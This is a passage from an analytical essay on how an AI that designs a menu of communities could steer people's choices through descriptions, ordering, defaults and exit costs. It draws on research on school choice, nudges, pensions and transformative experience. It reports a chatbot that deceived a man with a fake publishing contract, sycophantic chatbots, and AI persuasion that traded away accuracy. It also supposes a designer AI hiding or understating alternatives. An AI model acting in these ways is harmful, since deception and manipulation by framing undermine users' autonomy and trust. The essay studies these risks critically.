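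Under the plan the city adopted, the list includes every school within a mile of the child's home. The algorithm then adds schools by quality, which the city measured mainly by state test results, so that the list contains the two nearest schools from the top quarter, the four nearest from the top half and the six nearest from the top three quarters. It also adds some schools that are likely to have spare places and some that are open to the whole city. Parents rank the schools on their list, and a second algorithm assigns the places so that nobody can gain by ranking dishonestly. But a family has no way to tell the city that it would have preferred a school that isn't on its list.

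For a designed menu, this one has a lot in its favour. The rule is public and short enough to explain at a meeting, and elected and appointed officials debated it openly before anyone used it. It resembles a rough version of Raz's adequate range, because it guarantees every child a certain number of good options. *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (2018), by Daniel O'Brien, Nancy Hill and Mariah Contreras, found that children were travelling somewhat shorter distances, but that the plan had not given them equal access to good schools. Black and Latino children in particular tended to live in neighbourhoods with fewer highly rated schools and more competition for places in them.

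The rule guaranteed that every list would include good schools, but not that a child would get a seat at one. Two families might each have two top schools on their lists, while one had to compete with far more children for places. That family would have fewer real options than its list showed, and the city could find this out only by tracking what happened to the children who applied.

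## Deciding how communities are described

Suppose the designer adds W to Ana's menu. She has never been there, so she must rely on the designer's description. W is worth 9 to her and X is worth 6, but if the descriptions lead her to expect 7 from W and 8 from X, she will choose X and lose 3, as she did when W was missing. In general, if a description can shift her estimate of any community by up to e in either direction, she may choose one worth as much as 2e less to her than the best on the menu. This is because the best community can look worse than it is by e while another looks better by e. A founding right doesn't help, since W already exists and Ana believes she has considered it and turned it down.

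### Two true accounts of one village

The designer doesn't have to lie to do this. Take an invented religious farming community called Aldermoor. One description might run:

> Four hundred people farm the Aldermoor valley and eat supper together every evening. Nobody pays rent or has a mortgage. When members grow old or fall ill, their neighbours nurse them at home. The day begins and ends with singing in the meeting house. Seven in ten children who grow up in Aldermoor still live there at thirty.

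Another might run:

> Members of Aldermoor hand over their savings when they join and do not get them back if they leave. Work starts at half past five, six days a week, and everyone attends worship twice a day. A council of elders assigns jobs and must approve any marriage. Three in ten people who grow up in Aldermoor live elsewhere by age thirty.

Both descriptions are true of the same place. The first would appeal to people who are lonely or worried about who will look after them in old age. The second would put off most of those people, though it might attract a few who want a strict life.

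Some of the difference comes from selection, since only the first account mentions nursing and only the second mentions the elders. But much of it comes from describing the same facts differently. Nobody pays rent because the community owns everything, including what members used to own. The singing in one account is the worship in the other. Both accounts end with the same figure, given once as people who stayed and once as people who left. A reader of the first account is also likely to compare Aldermoor with living alone in an expensive city, while a reader of the second is likely to compare it with a life in which she keeps her wages and marries whom she likes.

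Printing both accounts together would be an improvement, but the designer could still change how attractive Aldermoor looks just by changing what surrounds them on the menu.

### Neighbours on the page

Aldermoor looks relaxed if the designer lists it under religious communities, next to enclosed orders that keep silence, and severe if the designer lists it under farming communities, next to villages where people own their tractors and stop work at five. Listing it under "places with no rent" reaches people who would never open a list of religious communities. People also tend to spread their choices across whatever groups they see, as Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb (2005) found in *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*. Someone drawing up a shortlist may take one community from each heading, so splitting "religious" into five headings would probably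 put more religious communities on shortlists.

Adding a community to the menu can change which one people choose, even when nobody wants to live in the added one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave people two options that were each better in some way, then added a third that was plainly worse than the first but not plainly worse than the second. More people then chose the first. A designer could steer people towards Aldermoor in this way by listing it beside a similar commune with longer hours and worse food. But the effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it mostly when people saw options as numbers in a table, and seldom when they saw pictures or tasted samples. So this kind of steering may work best on people who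 have only a description to go on.

Order affects experts too. Every week the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, emails economists a list of new papers in effectively random order. Daniel Feenberg, Ina Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to Be First* (2017) that readers viewed and downloaded the top paper about 30 per cent more often, and later cited it more often by a similar margin. Economists know about this sort of bias and had a professional reason to read further down. Someone facing thousands of communities would have much more reason to stop early.

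A ranking based on scores can look like measurement even when the designer's choice of weights decides the order. Suppose Aldermoor scores 9 for material security, 9 for company and 3 for independence, while a city district scores 6, 5 and 9. If the three scores count equally, Aldermoor wins by 7 to about 6.7. If independence counts double, the district wins by 7.25 to 6. The designer has to choose some weights, and Boston's officials made a similar choice when they measured school quality mainly by test results.

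An AI might apply priorities that none of its users chose. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested AI models on business decisions, including an open model before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The training changed which groups' interests the model ranked highest, but didn't make it even-handed. It also made the model less likely to change its recommendations when circumstances gave a good reason to. Park draws on an older distinction between formal and real authority to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can hold real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. Ana's position looks much the same, since she has the formal right to decide where she lives while an AI proposes and describes her options.

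### Why a community is harder to describe than a product

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that the usual theory of rational choice suits only middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics suits middle-sized objects. Buying a kettle is a middle-sized decision. A good description tells the buyer nearly everything she needs to know, and she can send the kettle back. For small decisions, Oxford University Press (2021) gives Ullmann-Margalit's example of picking one box of corn flakes from a row of identical boxes, where deliberating would be a mistake. Big decisions are those that change the person who makes them.

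She calls making a large decision deliberately *opting*. A person who opts knows that the decision will transform her and that she can't undo it, and she remains aware afterwards of the life she didn't choose. An exit right makes joining Aldermoor legally reversible, but it doesn't return the years a member spent there or restore the person she was when she arrived.

Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become the "boring type" his friends had become. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. The decision was a mistake by his old preferences but a success by his new ones. Ullmann-Margalit asks who can say whether he opted rightly.

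L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) added a problem about knowledge. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Falling in love can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*. Sunstein's *Deciding to Opt* (2023) discusses rare decisions that may alter a person's "core", meaning her idea of who she is and what matters most to her. His examples include becoming a monk and changing nationality. Joining Aldermoor would be a little like doing both.

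So even a complete and fair description might leave out what Ana most needs to know. Nor is it clear whether the description should serve her present preferences or the ones she would develop later. Suppose Ana would value Aldermoor at 3 today, but at 8 after living there for five years, while her present home is worth a steady 7. A designer that went by her present values would put Aldermoor near the bottom of her list. One that went by her later values would put it at the top, and could cite her eventual happiness as proof that it was right. The second policy is alarming because many places can make people content with them. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join. Nozick barred imagining people who are bound to love their world in order to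 exclude the extreme version of this, but ordinary emigration has a milder version of the same effect.

In a note, Ullmann-Margalit pointed out that marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population, so an institution could find ways to steer people's big decisions, for example by encouraging law students to choose legal aid over corporate work. A designer would observe millions of moves and learn which wording preceded which choice, whereas Ana might move two or three times in her life.

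### Opting, or only seeming to

Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with *converting* and *drifting*. A person who drifts takes one small step after another without noticing that they add up to a different life. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes converting as coerced, which seems too narrow. In her notes, Ullmann-Margalit counts being overtaken by love or ambition as conversion, along with entering or leaving communism, and none of these requires coercion. These cases more likely have in common that a new outlook takes hold of the convert before she has weighed it against others.

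Ji applies the three terms to AI. By ranking paths, formatting options and simulating advice, an AI can make one future look reachable and sensible while others become harder to notice. When the person then accepts, applies or doesn't object, everyone, including her, sees a choice. Ji calls this the "illusion of opting" and holds that it can happen even when there are plenty of options. In one of Ji's cases, a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry spent months talking to a chatbot that praised his work. The chatbot claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract for him and sent him to a real place in his town to sign it. When no agent came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

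The chatbot plainly deceived the guard. In Ji's less dramatic case, nobody tells the student anything false. She takes up computer science because AI makes the subject look valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs she hopes to get. Ji's remedy is "existential honesty", under which a system should state which values its advice assumes, what it can't know, and which futures it has made harder to see. Aldermoor's description might then say that many newcomers come to want what the community wants, and that no one can tell Ana beforehand whether she would welcome the change.

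The paper is a philosophical argument and offers no data. Its central idea would be hard to test, because someone who is happy with her choice and someone under the illusion may give the same answers. Ji accepts that teachers, families and markets have always influenced what people aspire to, but thinks the new danger is how quickly an AI can turn a vague attraction into a settled plan. That seems right about Aldermoor, where someone who liked the idea of singing could have a room and a start date by the evening.

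### Visits, and people who left

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. Having a child, for example, draws on abilities that people have used before, and they can ask parents who resemble them what it was like. Someone unsure about children could ask what changed for friends who never wanted any but had them anyway. She could then put rough odds on the ways it might turn out. Chang adds that how life will actually go matters more in such choices than how it will feel. Aldermoor's rule about savings, for example, is the same for everyone, whatever living there feels like.

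A designer could follow this advice quite closely by introducing Ana to members who resembled her before they joined, which would be better than introducing her to members in general. Chang warns that people may see an experience differently once they have had it, so testimony from members alone is suspect even if they are all sincere. If a hundred people joined and forty left, a visitor who meets only the remaining sixty will hear from people the place suited or changed. Those who left could supply much of what is missing, although some will have left angry and their memories may be no more reliable. But whoever chooses whom Ana meets has much the same power as whoever writes the description, and she may be less suspicious of a friendly person than of written text.

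A trial stay lets her see things nobody chose to show her. In a week at Aldermoor she would learn about the food, the hours and whether she can stand the singing, but little about growing old there or defying the elders. Catholic religious orders deal with this by making the trial long. A newcomer spends at least a year as a novice and then normally takes temporary vows for three years or more before any permanent ones. But by the end she has usually lost touch with her old life and absorbed much of the new one, so a trial long enough to be informative may also give her time to drift.

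### The lesson that parents might not want

Children can't do most of this. Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that somehow they must be "informed of the range of alternatives in the world". He saw that a home community might think it important that its young people not learn of a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, but he didn't pursue the problem further.

American courts have decided narrower versions of it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had mostly considered the parents' wishes, even though a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut and need more schooling. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against Christian parents in Tennessee who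 didn't want their children to read schoolbooks that described other beliefs. The court held that reading about a belief is different from having to accept it.

The elders of Aldermoor could reasonably object. They teach that God called their families to the valley, and a lesson that lists Aldermoor as number 412 presents that calling as a lifestyle, however it is worded. The child's claim to know that other places exist is stronger, because an exit right is worth nothing to someone who has never heard of anywhere to go. But the elders' objection is still relevant to who should write the lesson.

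If the elders write the descriptions that children are given, the outside world will probably sound miserable. If rival communities write them, they become advertising to twelve-year-olds. Alexander gave the job to UniGov, and an AI designer would be the obvious successor, but then every child in every community would get their first idea of how other people live from a single author. It might be better for children to hear from several people, such as someone who left Aldermoor at nineteen and someone who left a city to join it, with the elders free to reply. Somebody would still have to choose the speakers, but children who heard them disagree would at least know that the matter was open to dispute.

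### When families got information, and when they got help

Experiments on schools and housing suggest how much descriptions affect where people end up. In *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, Justine Hastings and Jeffrey Weinstein (2008) studied the school district around Charlotte, North Carolina, where parents could apply to schools other than their local one. The district's guide contained schools' descriptions of their own strengths but no test scores. Some low-income parents then received a sheet listing the scores, either because a federal law required it or because the researchers had chosen their child's school at random. Although the schools on offer hadn't changed, the share of parents choosing a higher-scoring school rose by several percentage points.

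The best evidence on where families live comes from *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in and around Seattle. The participants were low-income families with young children. They had just received housing vouchers, which cover most of the rent on a private home. The researchers labelled roughly a third of neighbourhoods "high-opportunity", choosing those where children from poor families had gone on to earn the most. In the first phase, half of the 425 families got only the standard briefing. The rest also got information about the high-opportunity areas, money for deposits and fees, and about six hours with a "navigator" who helped with applications, found flats and talked to landlords. Families could use their vouchers anywhere in the area, but the extra help applied only to moves into the high-opportunity neighbourhoods.

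Of the families with the standard briefing, 15.4 per cent moved to a high-opportunity area. With the full programme, 53.2 per cent did.

To find out which part had worked, the researchers ran a second phase with 287 families.

| What families received | Increase in moves to high-opportunity areas |
|---|---|
| Information and money | 8.9 percentage points (could be chance) |
| Information, money and limited help | 13.8 percentage points |
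| Information, money and full help | 40.8 percentage points |

No group received information alone, so the trial can't show what effect that would have had. Presumably it would have been no larger than the effect of information plus about $1,000 for acting on it. Most of the trial's effect came from the navigators. In interviews, families explained that after failed searches they had come to think of such areas as out of reach, and the navigators changed their minds partly by getting landlords to accept them.

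The programme worked just as well on families who told the researchers at the start that they didn't feel good about moving to one of these areas, raising the share who moved there from 9.1 to 53.4 per cent. Bergman and colleagues conclude that many low-income families have no strong preference for the neighbourhoods where they usually live. Their evidence that the navigators didn't talk families out of such a preference is that the families stayed. Three years on, among those who had found a home and kept their vouchers, 58.6 per cent of the helped families lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4 per cent of the others. In a smaller survey about six months after the move, 64.2 per cent of helped families were very satisfied with their neighbourhood, compared with 45.5 per cent of the others, although that gap could just about be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence that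 the moves suited them, but not conclusive, since people also adapt to where they live.

A designer could therefore describe every community fairly and still steer many people, by arranging the housing, paperwork and introductions for some communities and not for others. The contrast with Charlotte suggests that descriptions matter more when they are easy to act on. A parent there could act on a test score by filling in a form, while a Seattle family had to find a landlord. If an AI made moving house as easy as filling in a form, its descriptions of communities would probably matter more than information did in Seattle.

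### Talking it over with an AI

Ana would probably discuss the menu with the AI as well as read it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how such conversations affect decisions, using 1,500 people and thirty kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Each person faced ten of them and first reported which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned people to decide alone, to talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or to talk first to one told to be more flattering.

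The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent had expected the conversations to push people further apart. The more flattering chatbot left people about as far apart as those who had decided alone, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

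Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a flattering adviser brings up things people had overlooked. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot did somewhat better on tasks with a right answer, which supports this. Someone charmed by Aldermoor's singing would be better off if a chatbot mentioned the savings rule, even if it also warmly agreed with her about the singing. But it is less clear that people's tastes should become more alike. If everyone consulted the same AI about where to live, unusual communities might lose members who would have been happy there.

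The chatbots in this experiment also had no stake in what anyone decided. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with chatbots that were trying to change their minds. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with information, increased persuasion much more than tailoring the message to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Changing a political opinion has few practical consequences, so a decision to move house would presumably be harder to influence. Still, a designer trying to fill a particular community might do it by giving people many relevant-sounding claims, some of them false, in a conversation that looked like reasoned argument.

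### What leaving can put right

If the designer tells Ana that Aldermoor nurses its old people at home, and she moves there because she cares about that, it has persuaded her with a reason. She can check whether the claim is true, and if it stops being true, she knows what has changed. If the designer tells her that seven in ten members stay, when hearing that three in ten leave would have put her off, it has used framing, because the wording swayed her where the fact alone would not have. If it leads her to believe something false, it has deceived her, even if everything it said was true. For example, "No member who asked for her savings back has been refused" is deceptive if nobody has ever dared to ask.

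An exit right protects her fairly well against deception about the place she moves to, provided that daily life exposes it. If the designer told her falsely that work starts at nine, she will find out on the first morning. The effect of the designer's framing also tends to wear off, since after a few months she has her own impression of supper with four hundred people. In both cases she can leave, though she has lost the time she spent there.

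The right to leave does little to correct what Ana was told about the places she didn't choose. In the example at the start, she went to X expecting 8 and finds that it is worth 6. She still expects 7 from W, so she will move if the burden of moving is less than 1. Suppose instead that the designer had described X accurately and W as worth only 5. She would have gone to X, found what she expected, and had no reason to leave, although W is worth 9 to her. A designer that wanted people to stay would therefore do better to understate the value of the alternatives than to overstate the value of the community it favours.

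A person whose values have changed may no longer be able to judge whether the reasons that first moved her were sound or need correcting. A description can also omit facts about leaving. If Ana read only the first account of Aldermoor, she might not learn about the savings rule until she asked to leave, when the money she would need for a new start already belonged to the community.

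## Deciding which community people start in

Everyone has to live somewhere before they can choose where to live. Suppose the designer assigns a starting community to everyone who needs one, such as new arrivals and people whose community has closed. People tend to stay where they start, so the designer may largely determine where Ana spends her life, even if her menu includes every community and describes each one accurately.

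### Why people stay

Moving takes effort. Ana has to find a home, pack, and arrange a new school for her children, so she may put it off even when she knows it's worth doing. She may also never think about moving, since people seldom review arrangements that aren't causing trouble. Or she may take the default as advice, inferring that X is a sensible place for someone like her because an AI that knows thousands of communities started her there.

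Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, could keep Ana in X even after careful thought. Suppose X has a garden that she values at 5, Y has a workshop that she values at 6, and the two communities are otherwise alike. If she started in neither, she would choose Y. But if she starts in X and losses count double, giving up the garden feels like losing 10 to gain 6, so she stays. Attachment also keeps people in a community, but it takes time to form. After a few years in X, Ana has friends there and a neighbour she knows can mend a boiler, and she would miss them if she left.

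If an AI found people a new home and carried their furniture, the effort of moving is the only reason for staying that would clearly disappear. The AI could remind inattentive people that they can leave, but the designer would then decide how often to remind them and in what words. The advice implied by a starting community would probably carry more weight coming from an AI with a good record of understanding people. Loss aversion can keep people in place even when moving takes no effort. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Jack Knetsch (1989) gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered them a swap that took almost no effort. About nine in ten kept what they had, whichever it was, although students who could choose either divided almost evenly. Experience seems to weaken this effect. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market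 Anomalies?*, John List (2003) found that seasoned traders of sports memorabilia swapped much more readily than novices. People who had moved house ten times might likewise be more willing to leave the community they started in.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results from nearly 74,000 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely, with 46 clearly positive, ten unclear and two clearly negative. Defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had, though this comparison is only suggestive because the studies differed in many other ways. Letting people move freely between communities would leave both influences in place. *A meta-analytic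 cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which treats defaults as working through effort, found a similar average of 0.58 over 14 results, but with a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.

### Pension savers who did nothing

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) presents two well-known results. In an experiment on organ donation, 82 per cent of people agreed to be donors when that was the default, and 42 per cent did when it wasn't. Of those who had to answer one way or the other, 79 per cent agreed, so the non-donor default had apparently held back many people who were willing. The other result is from Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), a study of an American company's pension plan. About 50 per cent of new employees joined when they had to sign up, compared with 86 per cent when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

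Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes the same paper's finding that most automatically enrolled employees also kept the default savings rate and investment, a combination hardly anyone in the company had chosen when they had to choose for themselves. Some of them would have saved more without the default. In an earlier version of the paper, Madrian and Shea ran simulations in which automatic enrolment lowered total savings after only a few years.

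But people don't accept every default. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane studied 86 American firms that raised their default savings rate, for example from 3 to 6 per cent of pay. More workers then dropped out or saved at the lowest rates. He suggests this is because opting out takes effort. A worker who would ideally save 1 per cent accepts a default of 3 per cent because changing it isn't worth the effort, but if the default is 6 per cent, she switches to 1. If he is right, a designer could start Ana in any community she likes almost as much as her favourite, and she would stay as long as the difference wasn't worth the effort of moving. If effort were the only thing keeping her there, making moving effortless would completely remove the designer's power over where she ends up.

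Later research suggests that automatic enrolment raises saving less in the long run than first-year figures imply. James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine American pension plans and accounted for people who changed jobs, cashed out their savings or lost employer contributions by leaving early. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 per cent of income. The law article *How Behavioral Science Ultimately Fails Retirement Savers* also attributes much of the lost effect to savers moving money out of their plans. A default may therefore lose much of its effect when people have another reason to make a new decision, such as leaving a job.

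### Sweden's default fund

Swedish savers had fewer such occasions. In 2000 the government began paying part of everyone's pension contributions into investment funds. Savers could build a portfolio from 456 funds, and those who did nothing went into a cheap, diversified default fund, which they could leave at any time. Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu studied the choices of all 7,315,209 savers up to 2016. They conclude in *When Nudges Are Forever* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) that the effects of the original design seem to last "nearly two decades, if not forever".

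At the launch, the government and the fund companies advertised heavily to persuade people to choose their own funds, and 67 per cent did. The advertising then faded. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*, only 18 per cent of the next year's new savers did so, and by 2016 about 99 per cent of new savers were taking the default. Few people revisited their first decision, so how someone's pension was invested in 2016 depended a good deal on the year they joined.

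The default fund also changed after people were in it. From 2010 its manager could borrow heavily to invest more in shares, which made it considerably riskier. *The lasting impact of pension nudges* (2018) reports that only about 300 savers in every million left, although another fund almost identical to the old default was available. A designer, or the leaders of a default community, might likewise be able to change the community after people had settled there.

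People who had made an active choice mostly stayed too. In January 2017, journalists reported allegations of fraud at Allra, a company whose funds held the savings of 123,217 people. In the following week, 1.4 per cent of the savers sold. The auditor reported the company to the authorities in March and resigned, and a month later 32 per cent of the savers had left. These people had picked Allra from hundreds of funds, so getting people to choose at the outset doesn't mean they'll monitor their choice afterwards.

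Sweden's default pension fund did most people no harm. According to a Swedish Pensions Agency report, summarised in European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden's premium pension system outperform AP7*, only 13 per cent of savers who chose their own funds had beaten the default over the long term. Savers who ignored their pensions were mostly better off for it, although few can have known this. They would probably have stayed in a bad fund too, as most of Allra's customers did for at least three months.

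### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 400 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data to correct for unpublished studies that had found no effect, and the average fell to 0.04. Mertens and colleagues had classed defaults as nudges that change a decision's structure. The corrected average for that group was 0.12, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called that evidence undecided. In their reply, Mertens and colleagues described their 0.43 as "uncorrected for publication bias".

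Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrected models assume true effects are spread evenly around the average, which implies that almost as many nudges backfire as succeed. Yet 91 per cent of the published results are positive. Researchers may have hidden a great many failures, or most nudges may do very little while a few do a lot. We can't tell which from the data. The largest effect in the collection came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when the staff served bigger portions, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different things produces a meaningless number.

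Government trials are a better guide to what nudges do in ordinary use. *RCTs to Scale* (Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials with 126 trials by two "nudge units", teams that test such methods for governments. The academic nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those of the nudge units. Even the smaller figure may be a little high, since *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the units had reported favourable results selectively. But these trials mostly tested letters, emails and reminders. The Swedish figures cover a whole population, so selective reporting of studies can't have inflated them, although people cite the case partly because it is so striking.

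A designer might therefore achieve a lot by starting people in Aldermoor and very little by sending them a well-worded letter about it. But in the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, a default towards the desired option had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer.

### Funds are not communities

A badly chosen starting community would probably lose more people in its first year than a badly chosen pension fund would. A Swedish saver could go for years without thinking about her fund, but she couldn't overlook a community where she eats supper with four hundred people every evening. Most people also know more about what they want from neighbours than from a fund, and people with strong preferences are less likely to stay with a default.

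Later on, a community may be harder to leave than a savings fund. If a saver has stayed in her fund for sixteen years out of inattention, a clear letter might be enough to make her reconsider. Somebody who has stayed in a community that long may have made friends or married there, and a community, unlike a fund, can change what she thinks a good life is.

Adding people also changes a community much more than it changes a fund. If the designer sent every undecided person to Aldermoor, most of the people at supper would soon be there by default, and the singing would get worse. The Swedish authorities could compare the default fund with other funds by their returns, but no such figure exists for communities.

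The closest real counterpart is probably refugee placement. Between 1986 and 1998, Denmark assigned refugees to homes around the country, and they could then move if they found somewhere else. *Does Growing Up in a High Crime Neighborhood Affect Youth Criminal Behavior?* (Anna Piil Damm and Christian Dustmann, 2014) reports that about half the families it studied still lived in the area of their first home eight years later. The placement had a much weaker effect on where families stayed than the Swedish default had on savers, but the effect was still strong for a place the families hadn't chosen, even allowing for how hard it was to find other housing.

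### Two years in Stonebridge

Suppose the designer starts Ana in Stonebridge, a town worth 5 to her over the rest of her life, while W is worth 9. Moving to W would add 4, and the move itself would take away 3. But each year she becomes more attached to Stonebridge, which reduces the gain by 0.5.

| Years in Stonebridge | Net gain if moving costs 3 | Net gain if moving is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
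| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 8 | −3 | 0 |

After two years, moving would no longer leave Ana better off, although her right to leave has not changed. In general, if a person would gain g by moving at the start, the burden of moving is c, and attachment reduces the gain by a each year, then moving would leave her better off for the first (g − c)/a years. Removing the burden would give Ana eight years instead of two, but her way out would still not be permanent.

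Inattention does lasting harm here. If Ana puts off the question for two years, she will by then be attached enough to Stonebridge to stay even when she does consider it. A designer that wanted to keep her would only have to hide W from her for those two years, and could send her a full and fair description at the start of the third.

Ana's attachment to Stonebridge is a good thing. Her friends there are real friends, and by the third year she would be worse off if somebody moved her, which is a reason not to uproot people for their own good. But if she had started in W, she would have made friends there instead. If her attachment to W had grown at the same rate, W would be worth 10 to her after two years, while Stonebridge is worth 6. The shortfall is still 4, as on the first day. So her contentment after ten years is poor evidence that the designer put her in the right place.

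### What makes exit real

Dina was born in Stonebridge after the designer had placed her parents there. If her attachment grows as Ana's did, by age eighteen it has reduced her gain from moving anywhere else by 9. Even if moving is free, she would leave only for a community that would have suited her better by more than 9 from the start. Nobody has restricted her exit right, but political philosophers disagree about whether that is enough.

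In *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), Susan Moller Okin argued that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. Her main examples were girls in strongly patriarchal communities, who have the same right to leave as their brothers but find it much harder to use. Such a community may give a girl less schooling than her brothers, marry her off early and raise her to think of obedience as her nature. By the time she is legally free to go, she has few job skills and perhaps children to support. She may also find it hard to imagine herself leaving.

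Okin added that exit matters even for people who stay. Members who could plausibly leave have some influence because others would rather keep them, while those who plainly can't leave are easier to ignore. She also asked why a woman should have to give up her family and religion to escape unequal treatment, when her community could treat her equally instead.

Chandran Kukathas defended a much more limited right to leave in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and later in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He held that a community has authority over its members only because they go along with it, so it may not stop them from leaving, and there must be a wider society that will take them in. But it need not give them a liberal education, pay for their departure or make leaving attractive. In his view, what a member would lose by leaving may affect her decision, but it doesn't make her less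 free to leave. He also thought a way of life could be free even if people had not chosen it. Most people grow up in theirs, and he thought it mattered more that nobody forces them to act against their conscience.

A Canadian case shows how limited this can be. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite farming colony in Manitoba had expelled lifelong members who joined another church. The Supreme Court of Canada held that they had no claim to a share of the colony's property, since everything belonged to the colony. They were free to live elsewhere, but they would have to start again in middle age with almost nothing. Aldermoor's rule about savings would have the same effect.

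Kukathas had a serious reason for accepting such results. To decide which upbringings leave a child able to go, someone would have to judge how every community raises its children. That authority could easily end up making all the communities alike, which he feared more than bad communities. An AI with the job would be better informed than a human inspector but could also interfere much more.

Okin's view seems better at identifying the problem in Dina's case. It makes us ask whether her schooling counts elsewhere, whether she has any money of her own and whether anyone outside Stonebridge would take her in. It also discourages judging the town by averages. If three in ten people leave but nearly all of them are sons, the exit right does little for the daughters. Okin's remedies wouldn't remove Dina's attachment to the town, though, and it would be odd if they did, because liking her home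 town doesn't make her a victim of it.

Kukathas's argument for leaving communities alone also fits Stonebridge less well than it fits the Hutterites. He wanted to keep a central authority from interfering with ways of life that people had built together. Dina's parents live in Stonebridge because a central authority put them there. Someone who shares his distrust of central authority could consistently ask for more help for people in a default community than for people in one their families chose.

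### Asking people to choose

A designer could set no default and require everyone to choose. This works reasonably well for pensions. At a company described in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, new employees had 30 days to say whether they wanted to join the plan, and enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to sign up on their own initiative. According to the paper, active choice makes most sense when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, which is probably also true of people choosing a community.

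Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that requiring people to choose can itself be paternalistic. People sometimes decide not to choose because they're busy, know little about the subject or trust somebody else's judgment. An institution that makes them choose anyway, because it thinks choosing is good for them, overrides that decision. If Ana has just arrived and wants the AI to find her somewhere decent for now, holding her in a reception centre until she had ranked forty communities would be high-handed. Sunstein prefers to ask people to choose but let them take a default if they would rather not.

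That seems right for Ana, provided somebody really asks her. A person who has turned down the chance to choose is in a different position from one who never knew there was a choice, even if both end up in Stonebridge. The designer still has to set a default for everyone who declines, and if Sweden's premium pension is any guide, this could eventually be nearly everyone. *Refining the choice architecture in the Swedish Premium Pension* (Barr and Diamond, 2020) discusses a government inquiry's proposal for an intermediate step between the default and the full market of funds. A short list of starting communities might likewise suit people who want some say without studying thousands of places.

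### A starting place for each person

A personalised default would start each person in the community that the designer expected to suit her best. Human planners have had trouble doing this because people differ in ways that their records don't show, a point that *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* makes about savings rates. A very capable AI would presumably have less trouble. Kirk Bansak, Jeremy Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) tried something similar for refugees in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. They trained an algorithm on past placements in the United States and Switzerland, and estimated that using it to assign refugees to places would have raised their employment by roughly 40 to 70 per cent.

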